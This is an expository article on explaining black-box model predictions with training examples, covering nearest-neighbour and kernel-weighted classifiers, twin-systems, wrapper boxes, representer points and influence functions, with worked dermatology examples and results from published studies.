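# Judging a black-box model's prediction by inspecting the training examples behind it

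## What it means to explain a prediction with training examples

A case-based explanation, or example-based explanation, accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by showing the user a few of the examples the model learned from. Each example appears with its known answer and often with a number for how much it counts toward the prediction. Designers mostly use the approach for models whose inner workings no user could follow. It competes with a larger family of methods that score parts of the input.

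Suppose a doctor gives a program a new photograph of a mole and it returns "malignant". Beside the answer, the screen shows three photographs from the program's training data. Two are of moles that turned out to be melanomas, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the third is of a harmless mole, with a weight of 0.2. The melanomas' weights add up to 0.8, which is the program's score for "malignant". Codella, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Human-AI (CHAI)*, built a similar system from a public set of 2,000 training images, though theirs weighted every retrieved image equally.

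The program is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Each older photograph is a training example, a case the model learned from, with a known diagnosis as its label. The classifier is a neural network, which computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic. It is a black box because the intermediate results don't correspond to anything a doctor would recognise, so nobody can read its reasoning from them. Those results can still help find comparable photographs. Partway through the chain, the network has turned each photograph into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a program can measure the distance between two embeddings much like the distance between two points on a map. The training example whose embedding is closest to that of the new case is its nearest neighbour.

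Which examples are nearest depends on the embedding, and different layers of the same network can give quite different examples. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, used embeddings from different layers of one image-recognition network to look up the neighbours of a photograph of a blue car on a white background. The earliest layers returned pictures with similar colours but little shape in common. The middle layers returned cars with a similar hood and similarly placed headlights.

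### Cases in place of features

The usual alternative is feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, such as pixels or words, by their importance to the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers giving each input feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a neutral baseline, such as a black image for object recognition. For the mole, this would produce a map of the photograph highlighting the important regions. The doctor might learn that the dark rim on the left mattered without learning why a dark rim should count towards melanoma. Training examples would give her other moles to look at, along with their diagnoses.

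Someone who judges a prediction by its training examples does not have to interpret the model's internal features. This matters most when even the inputs are hard to read. In *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, Boström (2023) worked with chemical compounds that the model received as strings of 1,024 zeros and ones, and a score on one of those digits would mean little to most people. Boström argues for using examples, provided that they can be presented in an accessible form, such as images, and that there are few of them. Reading hundreds of examples, Boström warns, may be as hard as reading hundreds of paths through decision trees.

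The user still needs to be able to compare cases. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, treat this as critical because a similarity measure can have a good deal of expert knowledge built into it, and a novice who lacks that knowledge may not see why the retrieved case is relevant. For example, a dermatologist can make a useful comparison between three photographs of moles in which her patient may see only brown blotches. Yet example-based explanations are often promoted as intuitive. *Comparables XAI* (2026) reports that people regard them that way, and that users with less domain knowledge or technical skill tend to prefer them. Those users may still be unable to check the explanations they prefer.

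Dodge (2022), in *Position*, points out two practical requirements. The training data must still be accessible, and the designer must have permission to show it, which is an obstacle with medical records. Removing names may not be enough, since a combination of descriptors can still identify someone.

### Producing the prediction and resembling the case

A designer who puts a training photograph of a melanoma next to a doctor's new photograph may mean that the training example helped produce the prediction, or only that it resembles the new case, and the screen looks the same either way.

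Some models are built so that training examples produce their predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to the input and takes a vote among their labels, so those examples cause the prediction. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) proposes neural networks that likewise predict from a weighted sum of training examples. For such models, the examples are a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects how the model reached its prediction.

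An ordinary neural network, by contrast, predicts from the parameters it learned and consults no stored cases once training is over. A second program can still search the training data for similar cases and display them. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the fact for a model that was not built to give one. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call such a pair a twin-system and illustrate it with house prices. A network predicts a house's price, and a separate system uses the same data to find houses with similar features and offers their prices as the reason. Keane and Kenny acknowledge that this works only if the network is reasonably accurate and the second system gives features such as size and location the same importance the network learned to give them. The retrieved houses must also not relate to the new one in an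 overly complicated way, and the user must know enough to see the connection.

Dodge thinks it is a mistake to explain a prediction by showing neighbours unless the model itself works by neighbours or something close to it. Otherwise, "you are lying to people". Such explanations sometimes contradict the prediction they are meant to support. In earlier work on a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, Dodge and colleagues generated explanations of the form "the training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended". For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the label the model predicted.

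This objection seems right when applied to claims about how training examples produced a prediction, but it is less convincing against claims that they resemble the new case. If a dermatologist sees a confirmed melanoma that looks very like the mole in front of her, she has learned something about the mole, however the network reached its prediction. Dermatologists already have image-search tools that offer only this kind of resemblance, and *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* likens them to an automated search of the literature. Keane and Kenny draw on an older distinction between explaining how a system reached its answer and explaining why the answer is a good one. A case that merely resembles the new one can help only with the second. Dodge is more sceptical, and regards neighbours as context that does little to justify a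 decision.

A training example can also influence a prediction without being especially relevant to the case at hand. For an ordinary network, researchers estimate influence as the change in a prediction if a training example were removed or given more weight in training. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) note in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that the examples ranked as most influential tend to be outliers that affect many predictions, and these need not be especially relevant to the one being explained. For instance, the photograph that did most to push the classifier towards "malignant" could be a blurred one that shows nothing recognizable.

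Studies often don't say whether the training examples they show produced the prediction or only resemble the input. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models in place of human participants to test explanations, and its prompt describes the explanation as "the two nearest neighbors from the training data that the AI learned from". Whether those two records produced the prediction depends on the model, and nearness alone does not establish it, but a reader could easily conclude from this wording that they did.

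### Four tasks for the user

Explaining a prediction with training examples is supposed to help someone do a task, and user studies differ in which task they measure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of model explanations and sorted their measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and model. Within that range, four tasks matter most for training examples.

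The first is judging whether a prediction is right. The doctor should accept "malignant" when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following the model when it is wrong is overreliance. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests this by showing participants a record from a census data set, the model's prediction and the two neighbours, then asking them to decide what the real label is.

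A second task is to make a better decision with the model than without it. A stricter version, called complementary performance, requires the person and the model together to be more accurate than either alone.

In forward simulation, the third task, a person has to predict the model's output on a new case, whether or not it matches the true diagnosis. If the classifier will call a harmless mole malignant, the correct answer is "malignant".

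Training examples can also help developers find faults in the model or its data. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) gives an example in which a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images are labelled 0 but look like 6s, so a developer can start looking for the fault there.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another, partly because they require different knowledge. Suppose a clinic photographed most of its melanomas with a ruler in the frame, and all three training examples shown beside the new mole contain a ruler. An attentive user might work out that the classifier responds to rulers. She could then predict its output on the next photograph with a ruler, and she would have found a serious fault in the data, but she still wouldn't know whether this mole is malignant. An experienced dermatologist might reject the prediction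 because the mole is plainly benign, but have no idea what the classifier will do on the next photograph.

Judging a prediction and deciding what to do are about the mole, so a similar case with a known diagnosis can help even if it played no part in the prediction. Forward simulation and fault-finding depend on how the model works, so it matters whether the examples produced the prediction or only resemble the input. If the odd-looking 0s only resemble the misread 6, a developer could correct all their labels and find that the network still makes the same mistake.

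Judging a prediction and deciding on a diagnosis are nearly the same task when there are only two possible diagnoses, but they have different standards of success. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 moles out of 100. With the examples to help her, the doctor catches 4 of its 10 errors but also overturns 6 correct predictions, so she ends up right on 88. If she would have been right on 80 alone, the model and its examples have helped her a good deal, and a study that compared her only with her unaided self would report a success. But she would have been right on 90 if she had accepted every prediction without checking it. With more than two diagnoses, the tasks differ further, because she can know that a prediction is wrong without knowing which diagnosis is right.

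The same display can help with one task and harm another. The 0s that look like 6s are informative to a developer looking for bad data, but they can make the error look reasonable to someone judging the prediction. Ford and colleagues found that people rated wrong classifications as more correct when such examples accompanied them. Explanations can also affect self-reported and measured understanding differently. Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally improved people's sense that they understood a model, but results on objective tests of understanding were mixed. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly reports that, across the wider literature, the effects of explanations vary between tasks and study designs and can run counter to objective performance.

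### Where the idea came from

The method descends from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s. A case-based system solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones and adapting their solutions, much as a lawyer argues from precedent. It can show the user the cases it used, which its advocates regarded as a natural kind of transparency.

Neural networks, by contrast, were accurate but opaque. Keane and Kenny recount how two groups separately proposed in 1999 to explain them with cases. In South Korea, Shin and Park ran a network and a case-based system on the same data, beginning with semiconductor manufacturing yields. The network made the predictions, and the case-based system supplied similar cases to explain them. To make the retrieved cases reflect what the network had learned, the group tried several ways of measuring how much each input feature mattered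 to the network. One was to set a feature to zero, measure how much the prediction changed, and average the result over the training data. In the United States, Caruana and colleagues worked with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They compared patients by the activity of the network's hidden layer, an embedding, and retrieved the most similar ones. Caruana and colleagues reported no trials with users. Later reviews of deep learning regularly cite Caruana's paper as the origin of the idea and omit the Korean work, which Keane and Kenny consider more complete.

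In 2005, Nugent and Cunningham objected to the common practice of explaining a black box by approximating it with a set of rules or a decision tree. They argued that such a substitute either misses much of what the black box does or becomes too complicated to read. A real past case has the same simple form however complex the model is, and people rarely dispute that it happened. Their system makes small changes to the new case, runs the black box on each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. The linear model shows which features matter for cases close to the new one, and the system gives those features more weight when it searches for a similar training example.

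Nugent and Cunningham tried the system on a network that estimates blood alcohol. For a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The system retrieved a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and whose level was 21, and added a note that the longer duration and the smaller amount both lowered the second man's figure. They judged the result convincing, but in this paper that was only their own judgement. In a later chapter, *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) acknowledged that supplying only the nearest neighbour had shortcomings, and that users might not see why the case was relevant.

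Few studies tested these explanations with users. In a 2019 survey, Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results for work that paired neural networks with case-based reasoning to provide explanations. They kept 379 papers for a closer look and read 90 in full, of which 34 described true twin-systems. Among all the papers they examined, fewer than five had adequately tested whether cases make a model easier to interpret, a gap they list under the heading "The Embarrassment of User Testing". Ford and colleagues later gave the share as about 1%, which would roughly match four of the 379 papers, though the survey itself gives only the count.

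## Models that predict by weighting training examples

A designer who explains a neural network's prediction by retrieving similar training cases has to argue that those cases influenced the prediction. She doesn't need this argument if the model computes its prediction from the cases themselves. For example, if the score for "malignant" is a weighted count of training photographs, a list of those photographs and their weights is a complete record of the last step, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

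### From nearest neighbours to weighted averages

The simplest model of this kind is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, in which only the k closest training examples vote, with one vote each. The designer chooses k, often five. The explanation is short, but the cutoff is crude. When k is five, the fifth-nearest mole counts as much as the nearest, and the sixth is ignored even if it is only slightly farther away.

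Kernel regression, which Nadaraya and Watson each published in 1964, replaces the cutoff with weights that shrink gradually as distance grows. A function called a kernel computes each weight from the distance, and the prediction is the weighted average of all the training labels. For a diagnosis, a malignant example counts as 1 and a benign one as 0, so the average falls between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of "malignant".

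Both methods work well only if their distances reflect relevant similarities, and distances between raw inputs often don't. Two photographs of the same mole in different light may differ in every pixel. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) give an example of predicting diabetes from medical records. Voting among the five nearest neighbours on the raw measurements gave the right answer for 68.8% of 154 test patients. The same vote using distances in a learned embedding was right for 75.3%, ten more patients. The neighbours found with the embedding resembled the patient much more closely in blood glucose and body-mass index, the main risk factors, and less closely in skin thickness.

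### The deep weighted averaging classifier

In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith joined kernel regression to a neural network. An ordinary network for classification ends in a step called the softmax, which converts its last list of numbers into one probability per class. Card and colleagues removed the softmax and used that last list as an embedding. Their model then computes the probability of label k for a new case x as

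P(y = k | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·[yᵢ = k] / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖²)

Here h is the embedding of the new case, and hᵢ and yᵢ are the embedding and label of training example i. The square bracket equals 1 if the example has label k and 0 otherwise. The model adds up the weights of the examples with label k and divides by the sum of all the weights. An example at distance zero has a weight of 1, and the weight falls quickly as the squared distance ‖h − hᵢ‖² grows.

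Suppose the training data held only four moles:

| Mole | Label | Squared distance | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.1 | 0.905 | 35% |
| B | malignant | 0.3 | 0.741 | 29% |
| C | benign | 0.5 | 0.607 | 24% |
| D | benign | 1.2 | 0.301 | 12% |

The malignant moles weigh 1.646 together, out of a total of 2.554, so the probability of "malignant" is 0.64.

The doctor now looks at mole A and recognises a harmless growth that somebody mislabelled. If she relabels A as benign, only B's 0.741 still counts towards "malignant", so the probability drops to 0.29 and the prediction reverses. If she deletes A instead, the probability is 0.741 out of 1.649, or 0.45, which still reverses the prediction, but only just. *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022) studies a closely related model and gives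 the general rule for deletions, which is to subtract the example's share from the probability of its own label, then divide every label's probability by one minus that share. The rule is exact as long as the embedding stays fixed. For an ordinary network, researchers have to retrain the network or approximate the effect of a deletion.

However, 0.29 may not be the probability a retrained network would give, because the network learned its embedding from the same labels, including the wrong one. During training, the program predicts each example's label from the others in a small batch, then adjusts the network to make the correct labels more probable. This tends to move examples with the same label closer together. Training will have moved A towards the melanomas, and perhaps also other moles that look like A, including the new one. A network retrained with the right label might place all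 four moles at different distances, giving a probability above or below 0.29. A single wrong label among thousands probably has little effect on the embedding. If a clinic had mislabelled a hundred moles in the same way, the distortion could be serious, and correcting the labels without retraining the network would not remove it.

Designers can avoid this problem by taking the embedding from another source. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) describes a classifier that looks up nearest neighbours in an embedding a network learned beforehand. The paper lists "perfect unlearning" among the classifier's advantages, since deleting an image from the memory removes its effect completely. The classifier is somewhat less accurate than a conventional final layer fitted to the same embedding.

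Miftachov and colleagues' model deals with the problem differently, by building on tabular foundation models. These are networks trained in advance on many artificial tables, and they can predict the missing labels in a new, partly labelled table in one pass. Because the labels are part of the input, a corrected label changes the embedding as soon as someone reruns the model. The versions that skip tuning for each data set took two seconds or less per run on average, so a user could see the full effect of a correction almost at once.

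### The cost in accuracy

A network that must predict through its training examples can be about as accurate as an ordinary one. Card and colleagues compared their classifier with a softmax network of the same size on nine data sets of tables, images and text. The accuracies were within 0.3 percentage points on eight of them. On the ninth, Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land, their classifier scored 76.0% and the softmax network 77.4%. Their classifier also took about 50% longer for each pass through the training data.

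Wang and Sabuncu found larger differences, often in favour of the weighted examples. They trained image classifiers to tell apart 200 kinds of bird, 120 breeds of dog or 100 types of aircraft, among other things. With one standard network design, weighting all the training images cut the error rate on aircraft from 49.4% to 39.9% and on birds from 49.8% to 47.0%, but raised it on dogs from 37.4% to 38.1%. These classifiers were weak, so the results are better evidence about small data sets with subtle differences between classes than about the best available models.

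In the most recent comparison, Miftachov and colleagues replaced the opaque final layer of a tabular foundation model with a kernel and tested the result on 55 data sets. The kernel version had a mean accuracy of 82.87%, compared with 82.91% for a version with a conventional final layer trained the same way. The original model scored 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged many runs. The three groups used different networks and data, and none found a large general loss of accuracy. A designer who rejects this kind of model because of its accuracy should therefore have to show that it is too inaccurate for the task at hand.

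### How many examples a user would have to read

The complete explanation of a prediction includes every training example with a weight above zero, which means all of them with a kernel like the one above. Leaving out C and D hardly matters in the four-mole case, because A and B together outweigh them and determine the label whatever C and D turn out to be. But if the training data also included 10,000 distant moles at a squared distance of 7, each would have a weight of only 0.0009, and their combined weight would be about 9, more than five times that of A and B.

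Card and colleagues measured how many training examples it takes to determine a predicted label. For most test cases, they needed a substantial proportion of the training data to guarantee that no relabelling of the remaining examples could change the label. In practice, far fewer examples were often enough. On six of the nine data sets, the five nearest examples gave the same label as the full calculation in more than 90% of test cases. The figures below show the share of test cases on which a given number of neighbours agreed with the full calculation, for five of the nine data sets.

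| Data set | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, subjective or objective | 98% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Product reviews, one to five stars | 78% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Programming questions by topic | 81% | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| Forest cover | 76% | 77% | 77% | 83% |

On the forest data, then, a user who saw the five nearest examples would see evidence for a different answer from the model's in about a quarter of cases. Even the high figures need some care because they measure agreement on the label, not the probability. The disagreements also presumably cluster among borderline predictions, which users most need to check.

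Miftachov and colleagues measured how widely the weights spread using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as spread out as the actual weights. For the four moles it is about 3.7, since the weights are fairly even. When they tuned their model for accuracy, the perplexity averaged 29% of the training set. On a table of 10,000 rows, that would be like weighing some 2,900 rows equally, far more than anyone would read. Restricting the model to exactly five neighbours made every explanation short and complete. Accuracy fell from 82.79% with a tuned number of neighbours to 81.28%, which seems a modest loss for a complete explanation.

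Other designs shorten the list by changing what the model weighs. *GraphNNK* (2026) classifies networks of connected items, such as molecules. It finds the combination of nearby training examples, with no negative weights, that best reconstructs the new case, and predicts from the examples that remain in the combination. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (2025) predicts how long patients will go before one of several possible events. It groups similar patients into clusters and weighs the clusters, so coarser clusters leave fewer weights to inspect.

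Wang and Sabuncu went further and kept only one real image for each class, the one closest to the class's centre in the embedding. With the network described above, error rates rose by less than one percentage point compared with using every image. A model that distinguished only malignant from benign moles could in principle work from two photographs. But the doctor would then see the same two photographs for every patient, and she would learn little from them about the mole in front of her.

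### Flagging an unusual case

Dividing by the total weight hides whether any training example is close to the new mole, which the doctor would want to know. If we add 5 to each squared distance in the four-mole example, nothing in the training data is close to the new mole. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, about 150, so the malignant weights add up to 0.011 instead of 1.646, but the probability of "malignant" stays at 0.64.

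Card and colleagues use this undivided sum to calculate a credibility score. They set aside some labelled examples and, for each one, add up the weights of the training examples that share its true label. For the new case, they calculate a sum for each possible label. A label's credibility is the proportion of set-aside examples whose sum was no higher than the new case's sum for that label, and the predicted label has the highest credibility. If that credibility is 0.05, only one in twenty of the set-aside examples fitted its own class as poorly as the new case fits the predicted class.

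To test the score, they trained models on six of the seven forest types and then ran them on the seventh, where every case should have received low credibility. The new classifier's average credibility was 0.2. A softmax network, with a score calculated from its probabilities, averaged 0.9, so it rated the unfamiliar forest as an especially clear example of a familiar one. The choice of score partly explains the difference, because the new classifier's probabilities were also too high on unfamiliar data, and only its undivided weights showed that the data was unfamiliar.

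Users could easily misread the credibility score. On ordinary cases, credibility is spread about evenly between 0 and 1, so about a fifth of normal moles would score 0.2 or lower. The summed weights also depend on how many training examples a class has. A rare type of melanoma has few examples, so a typical case of it might look unusual beside examples from common classes. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* lists separate guarantees for each class as future work.

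Weights can also cast doubt on a correct prediction. In one of Card and colleagues' examples, the model correctly identified a picture of wide-legged trousers, and the closest training images looked similar, but their weights were low because most trousers in the data had narrow legs. Seeing the low weights would have given a user reason to hesitate, even though the images alone would have made the prediction convincing.

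### When the records are private

Hospitals often can't show one patient's photograph to another patient's doctor. Card and colleagues suggest displaying only the weights and labels in such cases. For the new mole, the screen would list two malignant examples at 0.905 and 0.741 and two benign ones at 0.607 and 0.301. The doctor would still have a better measure of the model's uncertainty, because she could see that the evidence is split and that some of it is close by, and the credibility score would still work. But she couldn't compare the moles or notice that A was mislabelled, so she would have little to help her form her own view.

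*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, notes that example-based explanations can breach privacy simply by revealing data points. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studied explanations that show the training examples with the most influence on an ordinary network's prediction. An attacker who queried the model repeatedly and collected these examples could recover almost the whole data set when the records had many features. People from minorities were at high risk of exposure, because unusual records tend to have more influence on training.

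Their attack used influence rather than kernel weights, but a weighted-example model has its own weakness. An exact copy of a training example is at distance zero from it, so the model gives that example a weight of exactly 1. Someone who already had a patient's photograph could submit it to the program, see a weight of 1 beside the label "malignant", and learn both that the patient was in the data and what the diagnosis was. Hiding the training pictures would not prevent this. A hospital could reduce the risk by rounding the weights or reporting only their total for each label, but this would make the explanation vaguer.

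### Support vectors

The support vector machine, a classifier popular before deep learning, also predicts from a weighted set of training examples. It looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Only the support vectors, which are the examples on the edge of that margin or on the wrong side of it, determine where the boundary lies. To classify a new case, the model multiplies each support vector's label (+1 or −1) by the vector's learned weight and its similarity to the new case. It then adds up these products and a constant, and the sign of the total decides the class.

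This looks like the weighted average above, but the explanation is harder to read. Support vectors are by definition borderline cases, so a doctor would see moles that were difficult to classify, many of them quite unlike her patient's. Every prediction also uses the same support vectors, and only their contributions change. In the simplest version of the model, the similarity can be negative, and a benign example then pushes the prediction towards "malignant". That can't happen in the deep weighted averaging classifier, where an example only adds to the probability of its own label.

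Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, count support vectors as a faithful explanation because the model's decision boundary depends on no other training examples. But they suspect that users would need to see the boundary to understand how these examples relate to the new case. Nobody can draw that boundary without distortion when the embedding has hundreds of dimensions.

### Wrapper boxes

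Card and colleagues had to train their network with the weighted average already in place. Su and colleagues wanted to use existing trained networks. They feed the embedding from the layer just before the network's output to a simple classifier, which makes the prediction instead. They call this classifier a wrapper box. It needs one extra pass through the training data to collect the embeddings, and the network does not change.

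They tried four kinds of box: a vote among the five nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a method they call L-means. A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no rules and predicts the majority label in the group. L-means divides the training data into as many clusters as there are labels and gives a new case the label of the nearest cluster centre. They attached the boxes to three language models, BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, all small by current standards. The tasks were to recognise toxic statements and to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

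The nearest-neighbour box stayed within one percentage point of the original network's accuracy in all six combinations of model and task. Most of the other results were similarly close. The largest drop was 4.0 points, for the decision tree on BART's embedding of the sentence pairs, where L-means lost 2.8 points. With Flan-T5, none of the boxes differed significantly from the network on any measure.

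Su and colleagues also describe a trade-off between complete and short explanations. Suppose a model uses n training examples to make a prediction and shows the user m of them. If m equals n, the explanation is complete but may be too long to read. Showing fewer examples shortens the explanation without affecting accuracy, but the user no longer sees every example used. Using fewer examples in the first place keeps the explanation both short and complete, but may make the model less accurate. For nearest neighbours, this last option looks best on these two tasks, since the results hardly changed in early trials as the number of neighbours varied between one and nine.

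An example from Su and colleagues shows a problem with partial explanations. The nearest-neighbour box classified as benign a statement that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves, which the data set labels as harmful. The closest training example was a similar statement about society's obligations, also labelled "harmful". A user shown only that example as the explanation would have seen evidence against the prediction. Su and colleagues suggest choosing examples whose majority label matches the prediction. Most of the examples shown would then agree with the prediction, but this would hide a disagreement that could have alerted the user to a mistake, as it should have here.

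A complete explanation of a prediction by the L-means box would have to include a whole cluster of training statements, because a cluster centre is an average of embeddings and doesn't correspond to any actual statement. Su and colleagues describe the box as reducing the training set to two or three examples that support every prediction, which understates the number of examples involved. With DeBERTa's embedding of the toxicity data, one cluster held 5,180 statements and the other 1,800. A designer can show the few most central statements, but they will be the same for every prediction that falls in the cluster.

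Finding out which examples a prediction depends on is easier with nearest neighbours. Su and colleagues remove the closest examples that share the predicted label, one at a time, and repeat the vote until the prediction changes. This takes less than a second per prediction because nearest neighbours needs no retraining. On the larger data set, the same search took about 5 minutes with a decision tree and 25 minutes with L-means. Like the correction to mole A, the search leaves the embedding unchanged, so it can't show what the network would have learned without those examples.

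Neither group tested how many examples people would want to see or whether they would reason well from them. Card and colleagues left user studies for later. Su and colleagues regarded the value of example-based explanations as already established, which is hard to reconcile with Keane and Kenny's finding that few of the earlier systems had been adequately tested.

A wrapper box explains its own predictions, which may differ from those of the network's original output layer even when the two are similarly accurate. On the toxicity task, the decision tree on DeBERTa's embedding was only 0.2 points less accurate than the network, but it identified 61.6% of the toxic statements, while the network identified 73.9%. Their accuracy was close because the tree raised fewer false alarms. The two models therefore disagreed on at least 12% of the toxic statements, and for those the tree's examples would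 have supported an answer the network didn't give.

The gap was wider when Su and colleagues wrapped general-purpose language models that had received only written instructions for the task. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 judged about 61% of the statements correctly. A nearest-neighbour box built on its embeddings, with an extra fitted layer in between, judged about 82% correctly. This improvement is unsurprising, since the box had learned from thousands of labelled statements and the language model had been shown none. But the two must have given different answers for at least a fifth of the statements, so a company that wants the benefit of a wrapper box has to act on the box's predictions. If it keeps the original network's predictions and displays the box's neighbours beside them, the neighbours are a post-hoc explanation, and the company has to show that they reflect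 how the network decided.

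## Finding the supporting examples of an ordinary neural network

With an ordinary network, a designer who wants to show the doctor why it predicted "malignant" has to estimate which training photographs influenced the prediction. Some methods search for training examples that resemble the new case in ways that affect the network's output. Others try to work out how each example changed the parameters, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output.

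### Nearest neighbours in the embedding

The simplest method is to look up the training photographs whose embeddings are closest to the new mole's. Each example's weight is its closeness, measured as a distance or a cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

A high weight means that the network represents the two moles alike, but it is weak evidence that the example helped produce the prediction. A photograph the network had never trained on would get the same weight if it had the same embedding. The network's last layer may also ignore part of the embedding. If one of the embedding's numbers tracks skin tone and the last layer gives it no importance, a mole can count as a close neighbour because the skin tones match, even though skin tone had no effect on the output.

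### Feature weights in a twin-system

A twin-system compares the inputs themselves and weights each feature by its importance to the network, so that the retrieved examples resemble the new input in the features the network relies on. For house prices, it multiplies the difference between two houses on each feature by that feature's importance, adds up the results, and retrieves the houses with the smallest totals. Suppose a 10 m² difference in floor area adds 1 to the total and a 1 km difference in distance from the centre adds 3. A house 20 m² larger than the new one but otherwise identical has a total of 2, and a house of the same size but 1 km further out has a total of 3, so the larger house ranks first.

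This fails when a feature's importance varies from case to case. Floor area might matter a lot in the suburbs and very little next to the cathedral, and a single set of feature weights can't capture both. Keane and Kenny call such weights global, as opposed to local weights, which are computed for each new case. The Korean group that developed the method compared four ways of computing global weights and found that the best choice depended on the data. It later found that local weights worked much better, but it got them from a network trained to produce feature weights instead of predictions, so the method no longer explained a black box's predictions. Nugent and Cunningham's linear model, fitted around the new case, supplies local weights for an existing network.

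Feature weights of this kind work better for tables than for photographs. A weight on the pixel in row 40 and column 60 would mean little, because a mole can appear anywhere in the photograph.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the last step of many networks can be rewritten as a sum over the training examples. The last layer computes a score for each class by multiplying every number in the embedding by a parameter and adding up the results. Designers often train with a penalty on large parameters, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay. When training settles, the pull of the examples on the last layer's parameters exactly balances the pull of the penalty. Solving that balance for the parameters splits them into one contribution per training example, and the score for a class becomes

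score = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f), with αᵢ = −(1 / 2λn) × ∂Lᵢ/∂scoreᵢ

Here f is the embedding of the new case, fᵢ is that of training example i, n is the number of training examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The dot product fᵢ · f multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they are alike. Lᵢ is the loss on example i, which is high when the network does badly on it. The derivative ∂Lᵢ/∂scoreᵢ is how fast that loss would rise if the example's own score for the class rose.

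With the usual loss for classification, αᵢ is proportional to the label, counted as 1 or 0, minus the network's probability for the class. For example, αᵢ is proportional to 0.3 for a training melanoma with a predicted 0.7 probability of malignancy, and to −0.2 for a benign mole with a predicted probability of 0.2. The weight on each example is αᵢ(fᵢ · f), so a large weight requires both a similar embedding and a label that the network still fits imperfectly.

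If a network was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit its last layer, with the penalty added, to imitate the original outputs. On a network for recognising ten kinds of object, the outputs rebuilt from the sum correlated almost perfectly with the originals, and the calculation took less than a minute. But the refitted layer is fitted only to the original network's outputs, not to the labels, so a wrong label affects it only to the extent that it affected the original network.

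The sum is exact, but it covers only the last layer. If a photograph helped an early layer learn to detect dark rims, the sum leaves out that contribution. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, lists this limit as the method's main drawback. The survey adds that the method could count as a way of building an interpretable model, since it depends on a penalised last layer.

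### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a network's prediction would change if one training example had been missing. The direct test is to delete the example and retrain, but testing every example in a data set of 50,000 photographs would take 50,000 retrainings. They instead adapted influence functions, a tool from statistics, to estimate the change from the trained network.

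The idea is to give example z slightly more weight in training and calculate how the best parameters would shift, then how that shift would change the loss on the new case. The result is

influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training example with its label, and z_test is the new case with the label under examination.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It has one number per parameter, which gives how fast the loss on z would rise if that parameter rose slightly. ∇L(z_test) is the same for the new case.
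- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply that loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their trained values.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. It converts the push from z into a movement of the parameters, which is large in directions where the other training examples offer little resistance.
- The raised T means that the program multiplies the gradient of the new case by that movement, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

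The formula gives the change in the loss on the new case per unit of extra weight on z. A negative value means z lowers the loss, so z supports the label. Removing z takes away a weight of 1/n, so the loss changes by about −influence/n. Many later papers flip the sign so that supporting examples have positive scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for instance, a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence.

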